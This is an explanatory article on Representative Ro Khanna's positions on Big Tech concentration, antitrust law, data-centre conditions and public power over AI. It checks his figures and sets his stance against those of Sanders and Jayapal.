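# Ro Khanna on Big Tech Concentration, Antitrust and Power over AI

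## Who is Ro Khanna, and why does he say a few companies hold too much power over AI?

Ro Khanna is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives for California's 17th district, in Silicon Valley, where Apple has its headquarters and Google and Stanford University are close by. He argues that a handful of technology companies and their owners hold too much power over the American economy and artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026 he won a sixth term, with about 71 percent of the votes counted when the race was called, according to IANS's *Outspoken critic of Trump's tariffs on India, Ro Khanna wins sixth term* (2026).

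Khanna is a lawyer who studied economics at the University of Chicago. He was a deputy assistant secretary in the Commerce Department under President Obama (Angwin, 2022), though he has since called himself a former "deputy secretary", a much higher rank. In November 2026 he was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party, of the House committee on competition with China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026).

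Khanna criticises the industry that many of his donors work in. He takes no money from lobbyists or from political action committees (PACs), the funds through which companies and interest groups give to candidates. But Google employees were his top contributors when Angwin interviewed him, and he readily agreed that many people at Google and other technology companies had supported him. That support was not enough to win him a seat in Congress in 2014, when he lost to Mike Honda, who told him afterwards that parent-teacher leaders outnumber tech leaders.

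Antitrust law prohibits monopolisation, collusion and mergers that lessen competition. In the United States it is based mainly on the Sherman and Clayton Acts. It deals mainly with market power, a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing its customers. Training and running the most capable AI models takes so much compute (chips and data centres) that few companies can pay for it. This is one reason why worries about concentration in older technology markets have extended to AI.

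### The argument of the Stanford speech

Khanna set out his case in a speech on 20 February 2026, at a Stanford town hall with Senator Bernie Sanders. He adapted the speech as an op-ed for Fox News (Khanna, 2026).

Khanna starts by arguing that taxpayers and philanthropists paid for early AI research at Dartmouth, MIT and Stanford. He cites two Stanford projects: ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures on which researchers trained image-recognition programs, and the Digital Library Project, which helped give rise to Google. The day before the speech, in *Talking With Ro Khanna* (2026), he told the economist Paul Krugman that the public funders included the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Private firms then scaled the technology. Khanna grants that their founders took risks and showed skill and imagination, but he argues that they owe the public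 something in return because they built on a foundation the public had laid.

Khanna's history is roughly right but sometimes careless. In *AI for the People*, a manifesto he published in The Nation in April, Khanna (2026) credits ImageNet with helping give birth to Google, which started in 1998, about a decade before ImageNet existed. It is harder to say how much the founders owe. Public research was open to everyone, including the firms that failed, and successful companies already pay some of it back in taxes. Khanna doesn't calculate the debt and says only that "at least, a little is expected" of those who have received a lot. He has also acknowledged that the money now comes from elsewhere, telling Albergotti (2023) in *Rep. Ro Khanna on AI worries*, an interview for the news site Semafor, that the commercial sector was developing 11 of the 14 technologies the Defense Department considered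 critical. His public-investment argument therefore works better as a moral claim on the gains than as a description of who pays for AI today.

Khanna says the gains went to a few owners, who are now using their wealth to take control of the economy, the media and politics. If AI is left to them, he says, they will use it to eliminate jobs, extract profits and hook people on outrage. He told Krugman that greed is only part of it, and that some technology leaders sincerely believe they allocate capital better than a democratic public would. At a meeting that same morning, he said, somebody asked why the country needs a government at all. Khanna finds this attitude more dangerous than greed because people who hold it assume they have a right to govern. This is one politician's report of private conversations, and he said it does not describe all of Silicon Valley.

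There is better evidence for the link between wealth and politics. Gabriel Zucman, an economist who studies extreme wealth, told Krugman (2026) in *Talking Again With Gabriel Zucman* that billionaires accounted for 19 percent of political spending in the 2024 federal elections. Billionaires can also buy media companies and fund think tanks. The 19 percent figure covers billionaires in every industry. For technology companies, Fortune (2026) cites a count by the reform group Issue One showing that eleven of them spent $20 million on lobbying in the first three months of 2026, and that the industry's lobbying has nearly doubled since 2020.

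Spending is not the same as winning, however. Khanna himself points out that Congress rejected the Trump administration's repeated attempts to slip language against AI regulation into federal bills. And Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's election money, found no spending by AI or cryptocurrency PACs in his own 2026 race. (It was a safe seat, so this may say little about the industry's reach elsewhere.)

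### "AI democratist"

At Stanford, Khanna called himself an "AI democratist" rather than an AI "accelerationist" or an AI "doomer". Accelerationists want to develop AI as fast as possible. "Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly name for people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. The day before, Khanna had told Krugman that being an "AI democrat" means believing there should be democratic accountability for how the country develops AI.

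Accelerationists and doomers disagree about how dangerous AI is and how fast to build it, whereas Khanna's term, "democratist", is about who decides. A democratist could in principle favour building AI quickly or slowly, depending on what voters wanted. In practice, Khanna has used the word to mark out a middle position. When he used it again in April, he also declined to back the moratorium on new data centres that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed, as Broadband Breakfast's *Silicon Valley Progressive Democrat Calls for ‘New Social Contract’ for AI* (2026) reported.

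Khanna's middle position has since moved much closer to that of the people he had called doomers. In February he told Krugman that he did not know how great the danger from AI was, and that jobs were the more immediate concern. By September he was convening a hearing on a US-China agreement to pace AI development and address loss of control, according to an announcement by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026). He was also preparing a safety bill that cited the risk of extinction, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

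Krugman questioned who would hold AI companies to account, since few members of Congress understand the technology as well as Khanna does. Khanna's answer is a federal agency with expert staff, like those for nuclear power and aviation.

### Checking the figures

Khanna says that the companies within fifty miles of his district are worth over $18 trillion by market capitalisation (share price multiplied by number of shares). In 2022 he told Angwin the figure was $11 trillion. The $18 trillion was "nearly one-third" of the US stock market in the Stanford speech and "more than one-quarter" in The Nation; 29 percent would fit both descriptions. His list of local companies is a little too broad, since it includes Tesla, which moved its headquarters to Texas in 2021.

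The mistake is in the next sentence of the speech, which treats a third of the stock market as a third of "our nation's wealth". Americans also own houses, bank deposits, pensions and private businesses. Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), so a third of the stock market would be about a ninth of household wealth. A direct calculation gives slightly less. The Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* (2026) puts the net worth of American households and nonprofit organisations at $182.3 trillion at the end of 2025, and $18 trillion is just under 10 percent of that. Foreign investors own some of these shares, so the amount Americans own is even smaller.

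His other headline figure is that about 19 billionaires have $3.4 trillion, equal to 12.5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the goods and services the country produces in a year. The percentage doesn't match the dollar amount. The Federal Reserve puts total nonfinancial debt in mid-2026 at $84.1 trillion, or 2.59 times GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.5 trillion. $3.4 trillion is 10.5 percent of that. GDP was a bit lower in February, but not by enough to explain the difference.

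The likely explanation is that Khanna took a percentage of national income and called it a percentage of GDP. Zucman (2026), in *We Need to Tax Billionaires*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, compares the wealth of the 19 richest American households with national income. National income is smaller than GDP because it leaves out the part of production that only replaces worn-out buildings and machines. A closely related measure, the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Net national product* (2026), was $26.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, and $3.4 trillion is 13 percent of that. Khanna or his staff had apparently noticed the error by April, since the version in The Nation has $3.3 trillion and 10 percent, which is about right.

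The fortunes then grew, and in July Zucman told Krugman that the 20 richest held 2.0 to 2.2 percent of household wealth, equivalent to 12 or 13 percent of GDP. This fits the Federal Reserve's numbers for mid-2026, which would put those fortunes at roughly $3.9 to $4.3 trillion. So Khanna's 12.5 percent was too high in February but roughly correct by the summer.

The wealth of these 19 people equals 12 percent of GDP, but that does not mean they own an eighth of the economy. GDP is what the country produces in one year, while wealth is what people have accumulated. Total household wealth is about six times GDP, so 2 percent of it equals 12 percent of GDP. Zucman thinks both ratios are useful. The share of wealth measures inequality, and the comparison with GDP gives a sense of how much the very rich could buy, including political influence. Not all of the very richest are technology owners,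 since the heirs to the Walmart fortune are among them.

Khanna also says that today's top fortunes are nearly three times as large, relative to the economy, as those at the peak of the Gilded Age, the era of railway and oil magnates in the late nineteenth century. There is good evidence that they are larger. Krugman (2026) compared the richest 5 Americans of 1918 with the richest 15 of 2025, to allow for population growth, and found much greater concentration now, whether he measured their fortunes against total wealth or GDP. But only a couple of dozen people at the very top hold a record share. According to an essay from the Stone Center (2025), a research centre on inequality, the richest few hundred or few thousand Americans hold about the same share of wealth as their counterparts did around 1900. The rise at the very top is also recent. Quartz reports Zucman's estimate that the top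 19 households' share of national wealth grew from 1.2 percent in 2023 to 1.8 percent in 2024.

### From balance to "tech lords"

Khanna spoke differently in April 2023, when he told Albergotti that "there has to be a balance". He said people had once celebrated technology without seeing its blind spots, and had then become too critical of it. He wanted proper antitrust rules, and AI regulation that would not stifle innovation. He called Elon Musk a brilliant entrepreneur and said Democrats should engage with him.

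By September 2025, Khanna was complaining that the trouble with AI was the lack of any regulation, according to Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Silicon Valley’s Congressman Is Taking on AI, Hawking Wealth Tax* (2026) dates Silicon Valley's break with him to late December 2025. Khanna supports a proposed one-time 5 percent tax on California's billionaires, and he told Krugman that his calls to tax them more had not gone over well. At Stanford, he promised "no surrender to tech lords". By June 2026, Musk had called for his imprisonment, according to Krugman's *Catching Up With Ro Khanna* (2026).

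Some of this is a change of tone. In 2022 Khanna was already emphasizing democratic accountability for technology and the poverty of East San Jose amid trillions of dollars of market value, and in 2026 he still praised the skill of entrepreneurs. But what he objects to has also changed. In 2023 he objected to companies "taking advantage of their own position", a complaint about how firms behave in markets. In 2026 he objects mainly to how much a small number of people own and what they do with it.

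### What antitrust law can reach

That change matters because Khanna often runs together market power, personal wealth and political power, and the law treats them very differently.

Antitrust law deals only with market power, and even there its reach is limited. In the United States, a company may lawfully hold a monopoly that it won with a better product. It breaks the law when it gains or keeps a monopoly by shutting rivals out, colludes with competitors, or makes an acquisition that substantially lessens competition. A high share price is not proof of any of these. Nvidia, which designs AI chips, might be worth trillions because its customers can't buy suitable chips elsewhere or because investors expect demand for chips to keep growing, and the $18 trillion figure is consistent with both explanations.

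Antitrust law can do little to reduce personal wealth. When a court breaks up a company, the shareholders normally receive shares in the pieces. John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the Supreme Court ordered the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, because his shares in the successor companies rose in value. Antitrust can at most slow the growth of fortunes that depend on monopoly profits, so reducing fortunes requires taxes.

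Antitrust law has even less reach over political power. Under a doctrine dating to a 1961 Supreme Court decision, companies that lobby the government together generally do not violate the Sherman Act, even if they are lobbying for a law that would hurt their competitors. Limits on this kind of influence have to come from rules on campaign money, lobbying and media ownership, though antitrust may help indirectly, since a company with lower monopoly profits has less to spend in Washington.

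By this standard, the Stanford speech is mostly about wealth and political power. Neither the Fox News op-ed nor the manifesto in The Nation contains the word "antitrust" or gives a market share for any AI company. The closest either comes to competition policy is a demand that social media platforms open up so that people can connect across them. Khanna's case for antitrust comes from an earlier debate about companies such as Facebook, Google and Apple.

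## What does he want antitrust law to do?

Khanna joined that debate in June 2017, less than six months into his first term, when Amazon agreed to buy the grocery chain Whole Foods for $13.7 billion. On the day the companies announced the deal, he asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, to review it, Law Street Media reported. He expected Amazon to hurt local grocers and put pressure on wages, as he thought Walmart had already done, according to *Amazon-Whole Foods Deal Hurts Grocery Stores in My District* (2017), from his office.

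Whole Foods had only 2 or 3 percent of the grocery market, so regulators had little to object to under the usual tests. Khanna told International Business Times that the tests had become too narrow. He cited a 1966 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Von's Grocery*. The Court stopped a merger of two Los Angeles chains that together had about 7.5 percent of local sales, because it wanted to halt a trend toward concentration early. Khanna wanted to go back to the law as it stood before Robert Bork, the legal scholar whose 1978 book *The Antitrust Paradox* argued that only effects on consumers should count. Regulators would then also consider wages, jobs and local communities. He said that technology companies should get no exemption, but that regulators shouldn't automatically block a merger that helps both consumers and workers.

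The FTC allowed Amazon's purchase. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Effects of Consolidation on the Economy* (2017) recounts that Amazon cut prices on popular items the day the purchase closed and advertised the cuts as a result of the merger. Under an antitrust test based on consumer prices, such cuts are about the best evidence a company can offer in favor of a merger.

By January 2018 Khanna was one of eight founding members of a new House antitrust caucus, according to Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter, Jan. 11, 2018* (2018). He co-sponsored its first bill, which called for a study of recent large mergers, including that of Whole Foods, as Competition Policy International's *US Antitrust Bill from Keith Ellison Seeks Info on Mergers* reported. Two of the other founders, David Cicilline and Pramila Jayapal, later sponsored bills that Khanna opposed.

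### The consumer welfare standard

US courts have used the consumer welfare standard since about the late 1970s. Under it, they judge conduct by its harm to consumers, mostly through price, output and quality. In a typical monopolisation case, the plaintiff first has to show that a company has market power in a defined market, and then that it shut out rivals in a way that hurt consumers. The company can reply that its conduct has benefits, such as lower costs, and the court weighs them against the harm. Harm to a rival doesn't count by itself, since a better product also harms rivals.

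Supporters of the standard say it gives judges one question to answer and lets companies predict what is legal. Critics say it leaves out too much. Lina Khan, who became chair of the FTC in 2021, wrote as a law student that antitrust should also serve people as "workers, producers, entrepreneurs, and citizens." Khanna drew on Khan's work when he blamed Bork for the narrow price test, according to the Benton Institute's *Rep Ro Khanna (D-CA), A Silicon Valley Congressman, Takes On Amazon*.

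Khanna overstated slightly when he said that the law does not consider wages. Employers who agree with each other to hold down pay violate antitrust law. In 2022 a federal judge stopped the publisher Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because the merger would have lowered some authors' pay. But regulators had rarely challenged a merger over the wages of ordinary workers.

### The 2021 House bills

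In June 2021 Cicilline, who chaired the House antitrust subcommittee, and its senior Republican, Ken Buck, announced five bills on digital markets, and a sixth joined them in committee. ITIF's *The House's Antitrust Legislative Package* summarises all six. (ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a think tank that technology companies help to fund.)

- The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have banned self-preferencing, a platform's favouring of its own products over those of rivals that depend on it.
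- The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have stopped the largest platforms from buying companies unless they could prove that the target was no competitive threat.
- The Ending Platform Monopolies Act, Jayapal's bill, would have imposed structural separation, so that a company could not both run a large platform and sell its own products there.
- The ACCESS Act would have made large platforms let users move their data to rival services.
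- The Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act raised fees on large mergers to give the antitrust agencies more money.
- The State Antitrust Enforcement Venue Act let state attorneys general keep their cases in the court they had chosen.

The filing fee and venue bills became law in December 2022, but the other four, which would have applied only to a few platforms above a certain size, did not.

Khanna publicly opposed the whole package of bills, which the Judiciary Committee had approved without him as a member. The bills went "way, way beyond what antitrust laws have ever been", he said in the Washington Examiner's *Why some centrist Democrats oppose the bipartisan anti-Big Tech bills* (2021). He called them inconsistent with a hundred years of court decisions and not fully thought out, arguing that consumer welfare should still matter.

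This is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2017. He had wanted to restore an older law that protected small businesses even when consumers gained nothing. In his defence, that law applied to every industry and left judges to decide case by case, whereas four of the bills singled out companies by size and banned conduct in advance. But Congress has made similar rules before. In 1906 it barred railways from carrying most goods they produced, and in 1933 it separated commercial from investment banking. Those were rules for single industries and not antitrust law proper, so Khanna's remark was accurate. His objection is still weak, because Congress often passes laws to change what courts have decided.

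His complaint about the bills' drafting had more support. ITIF pointed out that Amazon might have to keep its own-brand goods off the first page of its search results while Walmart could still feature its own. Even Brookings' *The House pro-competition bills are a good start*, which welcomed the package, found Jayapal's separation rule unclear. The rule might only have stopped Amazon from selling own-brand goods, or it might have made Amazon choose between its marketplace and its entire retail business. Brookings doubted that a complete split would help merchants, because fewer customers might visit a marketplace without Amazon's own store.

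### A balancing test without weights

Khanna told the Washington Examiner that in place of the bills he wanted a "balancing test" that would keep consumer welfare and add "other metrics for holding these tech companies accountable".

Suppose the developer of a free AI assistant pays a phone maker $1 billion a year to make the assistant the default on the 100 million phones it sells. The phone maker passes half of the money on to buyers, so each phone costs $5 less. Suppose also that slightly more people prefer a rival assistant when they try both, but few owners ever change the setting.

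Consumers benefit here under a price test, because the assistant is still free, the phone is cheaper, and people probably use the assistant more. But quality may suffer. Many people end up with an assistant they like a little less, and the rival, with fewer users and less revenue, may never get the chance to become much better. A court can consider this harm under the consumer welfare standard, but someone has to prove what the rival would have become, which is difficult.

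A balancing test would let the court count other things. If the rival had to lay off 500 people, the judge would have to weigh those jobs against $5 off each of 100 million phones, and Khanna did not say how. One judge could ban the deal and another could allow it, given the same facts and law. Khanna did not name the "other metrics", but the natural guess is the wages, jobs and local communities he listed in 2017.

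An aide to Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose who also opposed the bills, told the Washington Examiner that courts could simply read consumer welfare more broadly and over a longer period. In the assistant example, that would address most of the concern, which is the loss of a better product later, without requiring judges to weigh jobs against prices. Khanna's test goes further only if one thinks antitrust should protect workers or communities even when a deal benefits consumers, as he clearly did in 2017.

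He also wanted to "vacate some key court cases" but did not say which. Congress can't vacate a judgment, but it can pass a law that overrides the court's rule. One candidate is *Brooke Group*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision that requires anyone who accuses a company of predatory pricing to show that the company is likely to recover its losses later by charging more. Khanna had complained in 2017 that Amazon could absorb losses and keep prices low, and *Brooke Group* makes such conduct very hard to challenge. Overriding a specific rule like this would probably change more cases than a new test without weights.

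### Klobuchar's bill

By early 2022 Khanna had found a bill he could mostly support, the Senate version of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act. Amy Klobuchar sponsored it, and the Senate Judiciary Committee had approved it in January. Khanna told Angwin that he "largely" supported Klobuchar's approach and thought it better than the House's, though he still wanted some unspecified "tweaks".

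This is less of a reversal than it looks. Klobuchar's bill did not include the House package's separation rule or merger restrictions. Its ban on self-preferencing was also closer to traditional antitrust law, because it applied only to conduct that would materially harm competition, while the House version made the platform prove there was no harm.

MLex's *Platform self-preferencing should be barred, Silicon Valley Congressman Khanna says* reports that Khanna also backs a ban on self-preferencing. The article is undated, so it can't show whether he held this view before he endorsed Klobuchar's approach. In July 2022 the executive board of the Congressional Progressive Caucus urged Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to hold a vote on Klobuchar's bill before the August recess, but he never did.

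### Buying rivals and buying start-ups

Khanna also told Angwin that he would undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and ban companies from acquiring competitors. But he would not be "overly restrictive on all mergers", because many start-ups plan to sell themselves to a larger company, and investors fund them partly for that reason.

Khanna's main example of a merger to undo, Facebook's $1 billion purchase of Instagram in 2012, is also an example of the start-up sales he wants to protect. Instagram was a competitor, but it was also a start-up with 13 employees and no revenue, whose founders sold it to Facebook.

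The problem is at least as bad in AI. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion, but the deal fell through. OpenAI had its own coding tool, so a ban on buying competitors would seem to cover the purchase. But Windsurf was also a start-up looking for a buyer. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Antitrust Risks in the OpenAI Windsurf Deal*, Ketan Ahuja, who had written about the deal, says that Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft bought more than 400 companies in about 15 years. Some of these small purchases became important sources of their market power.

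It is hard to tell good sales from bad ones by price, because the most dangerous buyer will often pay the most. Suppose a dominant AI developer earns $10 billion a year, but it and a rival would earn $4 billion each if the rival succeeded. An outside buyer would pay for a business that earns $4 billion a year. The dominant developer would pay to avoid losing $6 billion a year, so it can outbid everyone else. Founders and investors would like the higher price, but part of it is payment for ending competition.

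A workable rule could let a start-up sell itself to anyone except a company that already dominates its market, unless that company can prove that the start-up is no threat. The Platform Competition and Opportunity Act would have done roughly this for the largest platforms. Khanna opposed the package that contained it, and he hasn't explained how his own ban would differ. A ban on purchases would not cover deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff without buying the company.

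Undoing the Facebook purchases has become harder since 2022. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta, Facebook's parent company, still holds a monopoly in social networking, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube.

### Google, Apple and the companies next door

Some critics suspect that Khanna goes easy on local companies. Townsend's 2017 *New York Magazine* article, *Can Silicon Valley's Pro-Antitrust Congressman Navigate His Monopoly-Friendly District?*, raised this question. In 2022, KQED's *Do Federal Lawmakers Have the Stomach to Rein in Big Tech?* counted him among the California Democrats who had raised concerns about the antitrust bills, and noted that some of the delegation's arguments mirrored those of think tanks funded by technology companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California's U.S. House members take a rare bipartisan stance* was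 blunter about the delegation and listed the industry's donations to members, but did not mention Khanna.

Similar arguments don't prove influence, and the criticism from Brookings shows that someone could support the bills and still think them badly drafted. Amazon gives money to Brookings too. When Angwin asked about his support from Google employees, Khanna said he was proud of it but had also criticised the company. He cited Google's deal to be the default search engine on Apple's devices, which he called "too exclusive" in his book *Dignity in a Digital Age*. He thought Apple should offer people more choices. He was also backing Klobuchar's approach while Google was publicly criticising her bill.

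The evidence that Khanna protected his district is thin. He asked for a break-up of Facebook and only for more choice from Apple and Google, which are closer to home, but the cases differ. Facebook had bought its rivals, while the search deal between Apple and Google is a contract, which can be ended without breaking up either company.

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. Those payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021. Mehta applied existing law to a product that is free to its users, and found that Google could raise its prices to advertisers without fear of competition. So the consumer welfare standard works better for free products than the example of the assistant may suggest, at least when another group, such as advertisers, pays.

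The remedies were much weaker than the findings. In September 2025 Mehta declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He banned exclusive contracts, including contracts for Google's AI assistant, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it go on paying for default placement. A second judge had found that Google also held an illegal monopoly in advertising technology. In 2026 that judge too left the company whole, and the remedy includes a monitor, according to Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*

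Barry Lynn, who runs the Open Markets Institute, told Hendrix that the judges had been cowardly. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton put more of the blame on the government's lawyers. Google said that separating its systems was nearly impossible, and the government did not bring the engineering expertise to show otherwise. If Kshirsagar is right, Khanna's balancing test would not have helped. It would make violations easier to prove, but the government had already proved two. The government needed better evidence on remedies, or a law specifying when judges should order a break-up.

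### Antitrust and AI developers

Khanna has said very little about how antitrust law should treat companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He raised antitrust in his statement on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but none of the seven principles in his manifesto for The Nation calls for breaking up an AI company or limiting its acquisitions. The Human Control Over AI Act, the safety bill he was preparing in September, doesn't deal with market power either. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would outlaw self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until the federal government has safeguards in place.

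Sanders has gone further. In October 2025, four months before he and Khanna shared the stage at Stanford, he told Axios that the government should break up OpenAI. He did not say into what parts, and most of the worries he listed, such as lost jobs, AI companions and superintelligence, have little to do with monopoly. Splitting the company might increase competition and automate jobs faster. OpenAI replied that it was competing with much larger technology companies and had grown because people found its products useful.

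Jayapal's plan is more specific. She wants to separate the companies that own AI infrastructure from those that own AI systems, much as Congress separated two kinds of banking after the 1929 crash. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that she confirmed on 1 December 2026 that Amazon Web Services would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. Amazon's headquarters are in her district.

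The argument for such a split is that a company that rents out compute may favour AI models in which it has an interest, especially when chips are scarce. Amazon's stake in Anthropic alone added $16.8 billion to its earnings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI* (2025) counters that cloud companies compete too strongly for any of them to cut AI developers off from compute, and that their partnerships with developers are unlikely to break antitrust law. That may be right about current law, but Jayapal is proposing a new law. A harder question for her is what counts as owning an AI system. If a minority stake doesn't count, Amazon could keep its shares in Anthropic and would still have much of its reason to favour Anthropic's models.

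Khanna has made no known statement on either proposal. His record suggests that he would hesitate over Jayapal's. He opposed the 2021 package that included her separation bill, and the one break-up he has clearly called for would undo specific purchases of rivals. *Jayapal, Deluzio, Ryan, Craig Launch Monopoly Busters Caucus* (2025), from Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office, does not list him among the founders of the anti-monopoly caucus she helped to launch that year, though he may have had other reasons for not being one.

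The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which returned to Congress in June 2026, fits his record much better, but he seems to have said nothing publicly about the new version. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns in the institute's *Mornings with Brian Haldane* (2026) that the bill predates the generative AI boom and that similar rules in Europe have delayed some AI features there. The bill would probably limit how far Google could favour Gemini on its own Android phones. It might not stop an independent AI developer from paying a phone maker for the default spot, because the phone maker would then be favouring another company's product.

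## How would he spread compute, talent and the gains from AI?

Khanna has said far more about sharing what AI companies use and earn than about breaking them up. How far sharing would reduce their power depends on where that power comes from, and current figures suggest it comes more from chips than from models.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. It found that Google had the most, thanks to the chips it designs itself, and estimates that all Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent.

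OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing hardware from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and Anthropic 1.2 million. Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

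A lead in models is much shorter-lived. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity that October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI had estimated the average gap at around three months in October 2025, so the gap has stayed short but hasn't closed. The cost of a given level of AI performance is also falling, by about 13-fold a year according to Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate and 5- to 10-fold according to *The Price of Progress* (2025).

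So a company with the best model can't charge a monopoly price for long. But whoever runs the cheaper copy still needs chips, and the owners of the chips get paid whichever model wins. Concentrated ownership of compute is therefore the better-founded worry, though five owners who compete with one another are not a monopoly either. So far, open-weight models have restrained prices more through the threat that customers will switch than through actual use. Fortune (2026) reports that only 3.6 percent of businesses on the payments platform Ramp use open-source or Chinese models. OpenAI cut prices by 38 percent and Anthropic by 22 percent in August and early September, probably more because they compete with each other than because of open-weight models.

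### Terms for data centres

To spread compute, Khanna would attach conditions to new data centres. In the Stanford speech, as Fox News published it, he said technology companies should provide compute for local schools and libraries, create local technology jobs, fund start-ups, use renewable energy and dry cooling (which saves water), and pay their full electricity bills. In May he told the Bucks County Beacon, a Pennsylvania news site, that a company building a data centre should have to show beforehand that nobody's electricity bill would rise by a single dollar.

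The electricity condition is the most practical of these. Suppose a utility builds a $600 million power line for a data centre that will use 40 percent of its electricity. If the utility spreads the cost over all customers by use, the data centre pays $240 million and everyone else pays $360 million. Under Khanna's rule, the data centre would pay all $600 million. Some states are already moving this way. TechRadar's *A step too far?* reports that Oregon's regulator has approved a new rate class for very large users, and that Ohio's has approved a settlement on what data centres must pay. But a data centre that pays its full bill can still raise other people's bills, because its demand pushes up the wholesale price of power. Khanna also wants a massive increase in the supply of clean energy, which would help, but no company could probably keep a promise of "not a single dollar".

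Compute for schools and libraries is the only one of Khanna's conditions that would share the scarce input itself. He gives no amount in either the speech or the interview. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If every AI data centre gave away 1 percent of its capacity, the total would be between a fifteenth and a tenth of what OpenAI used. That would be plenty for teaching and a lot of university research, but Khanna would divide it among many schools, libraries and local employers, and none of them could train a frontier model with its share.

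A national pool of computing power would go further. The National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation started as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on government supercomputers and on computers that companies contribute. Khanna did not mention it in his Stanford speech, but his conditions could help supply it. Academics could then study larger models without asking the developers for access, which would weaken the companies' control over knowledge about AI, though not necessarily over AI itself.

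Khanna cites Singapore as a country that does this well. Gambino reports in *‘Slow this thing down’*, an account of the Stanford event, that by the "Singapore model" he means an emphasis on renewable energy and efficient use of water. The example is awkward for an opponent of a moratorium, because Singapore's government stopped approving new data centres in 2019. When it resumed approvals in 2022, it made companies compete for a small amount of capacity, partly on energy efficiency. The pause very likely gave the government more bargaining power with companies.

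### The disagreement with Sanders

Sanders wants such a pause for the whole United States. The bill would ban building new data centres and expanding existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office. Sanders said at Stanford that he wanted to slow the AI revolution and protect workers while policymakers catch up. Khanna said he wanted to "steer" it. In *Ro Khanna*, an April interview with Gillespie for the libertarian magazine Reason, Khanna said he did not support a pause on AI development, because AI could help find cures for rare diseases.

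Khanna and Sanders disagree about what data-centre policy is for. Khanna's conditions address a data centre's effects on its neighbours, while Sanders is using data centres to address AI as a whole. A moratorium has a drawback as a remedy for concentration, because it would freeze a market in which five companies own most of the compute and make their existing data centres more valuable. But it would give Congress leverage over those companies that local conditions would not.

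Khanna has since moved some way towards Sanders. In April he rejected the moratorium outright, but in May he told the Bucks County Beacon that "maybe" the country would need one if companies refused to meet his conditions. On 6 August he introduced a "Data Center Bill of Rights", which would prohibit data centres within 2,500 feet of homes, schools, childcare facilities, hospitals and nursing homes, according to his office's *Rep. Khanna Introduces Data Center Bill of Rights* (2026). The bill would also let communities reject any data centre and prevent states from overruling them, MeriTalk reports. He also called for a pause on data centres in Pennsylvania, his home state, until it enacts further protections. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that on a recent tour there, people had raised data centres with him more than any other issue. By late August he and Ocasio-Cortez were the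 only potential 2028 presidential candidates to have supported a pause of any kind, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

Under the 2,500-foot rule, a single house would bar data centres from about 450 acres around it. TechRadar objects that the rule would just move data centres to the countryside. The local veto partly answers this, because rural communities could refuse them too. But the measure is a House resolution and would have no legal force even if it passed. Khanna's office also notes in the text that even the largest data centres often employ fewer than 150 permanent workers, which makes them a poor source of the local technology jobs he hopes for.

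Cohen's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* (2026) presents the resolution and the moratorium bill as competing visions. The Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that a group of House Democrats was still urging the moratorium's passage on 17 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. President Trump, who wants more data centres, could veto the bill.

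### Jobs outside Silicon Valley

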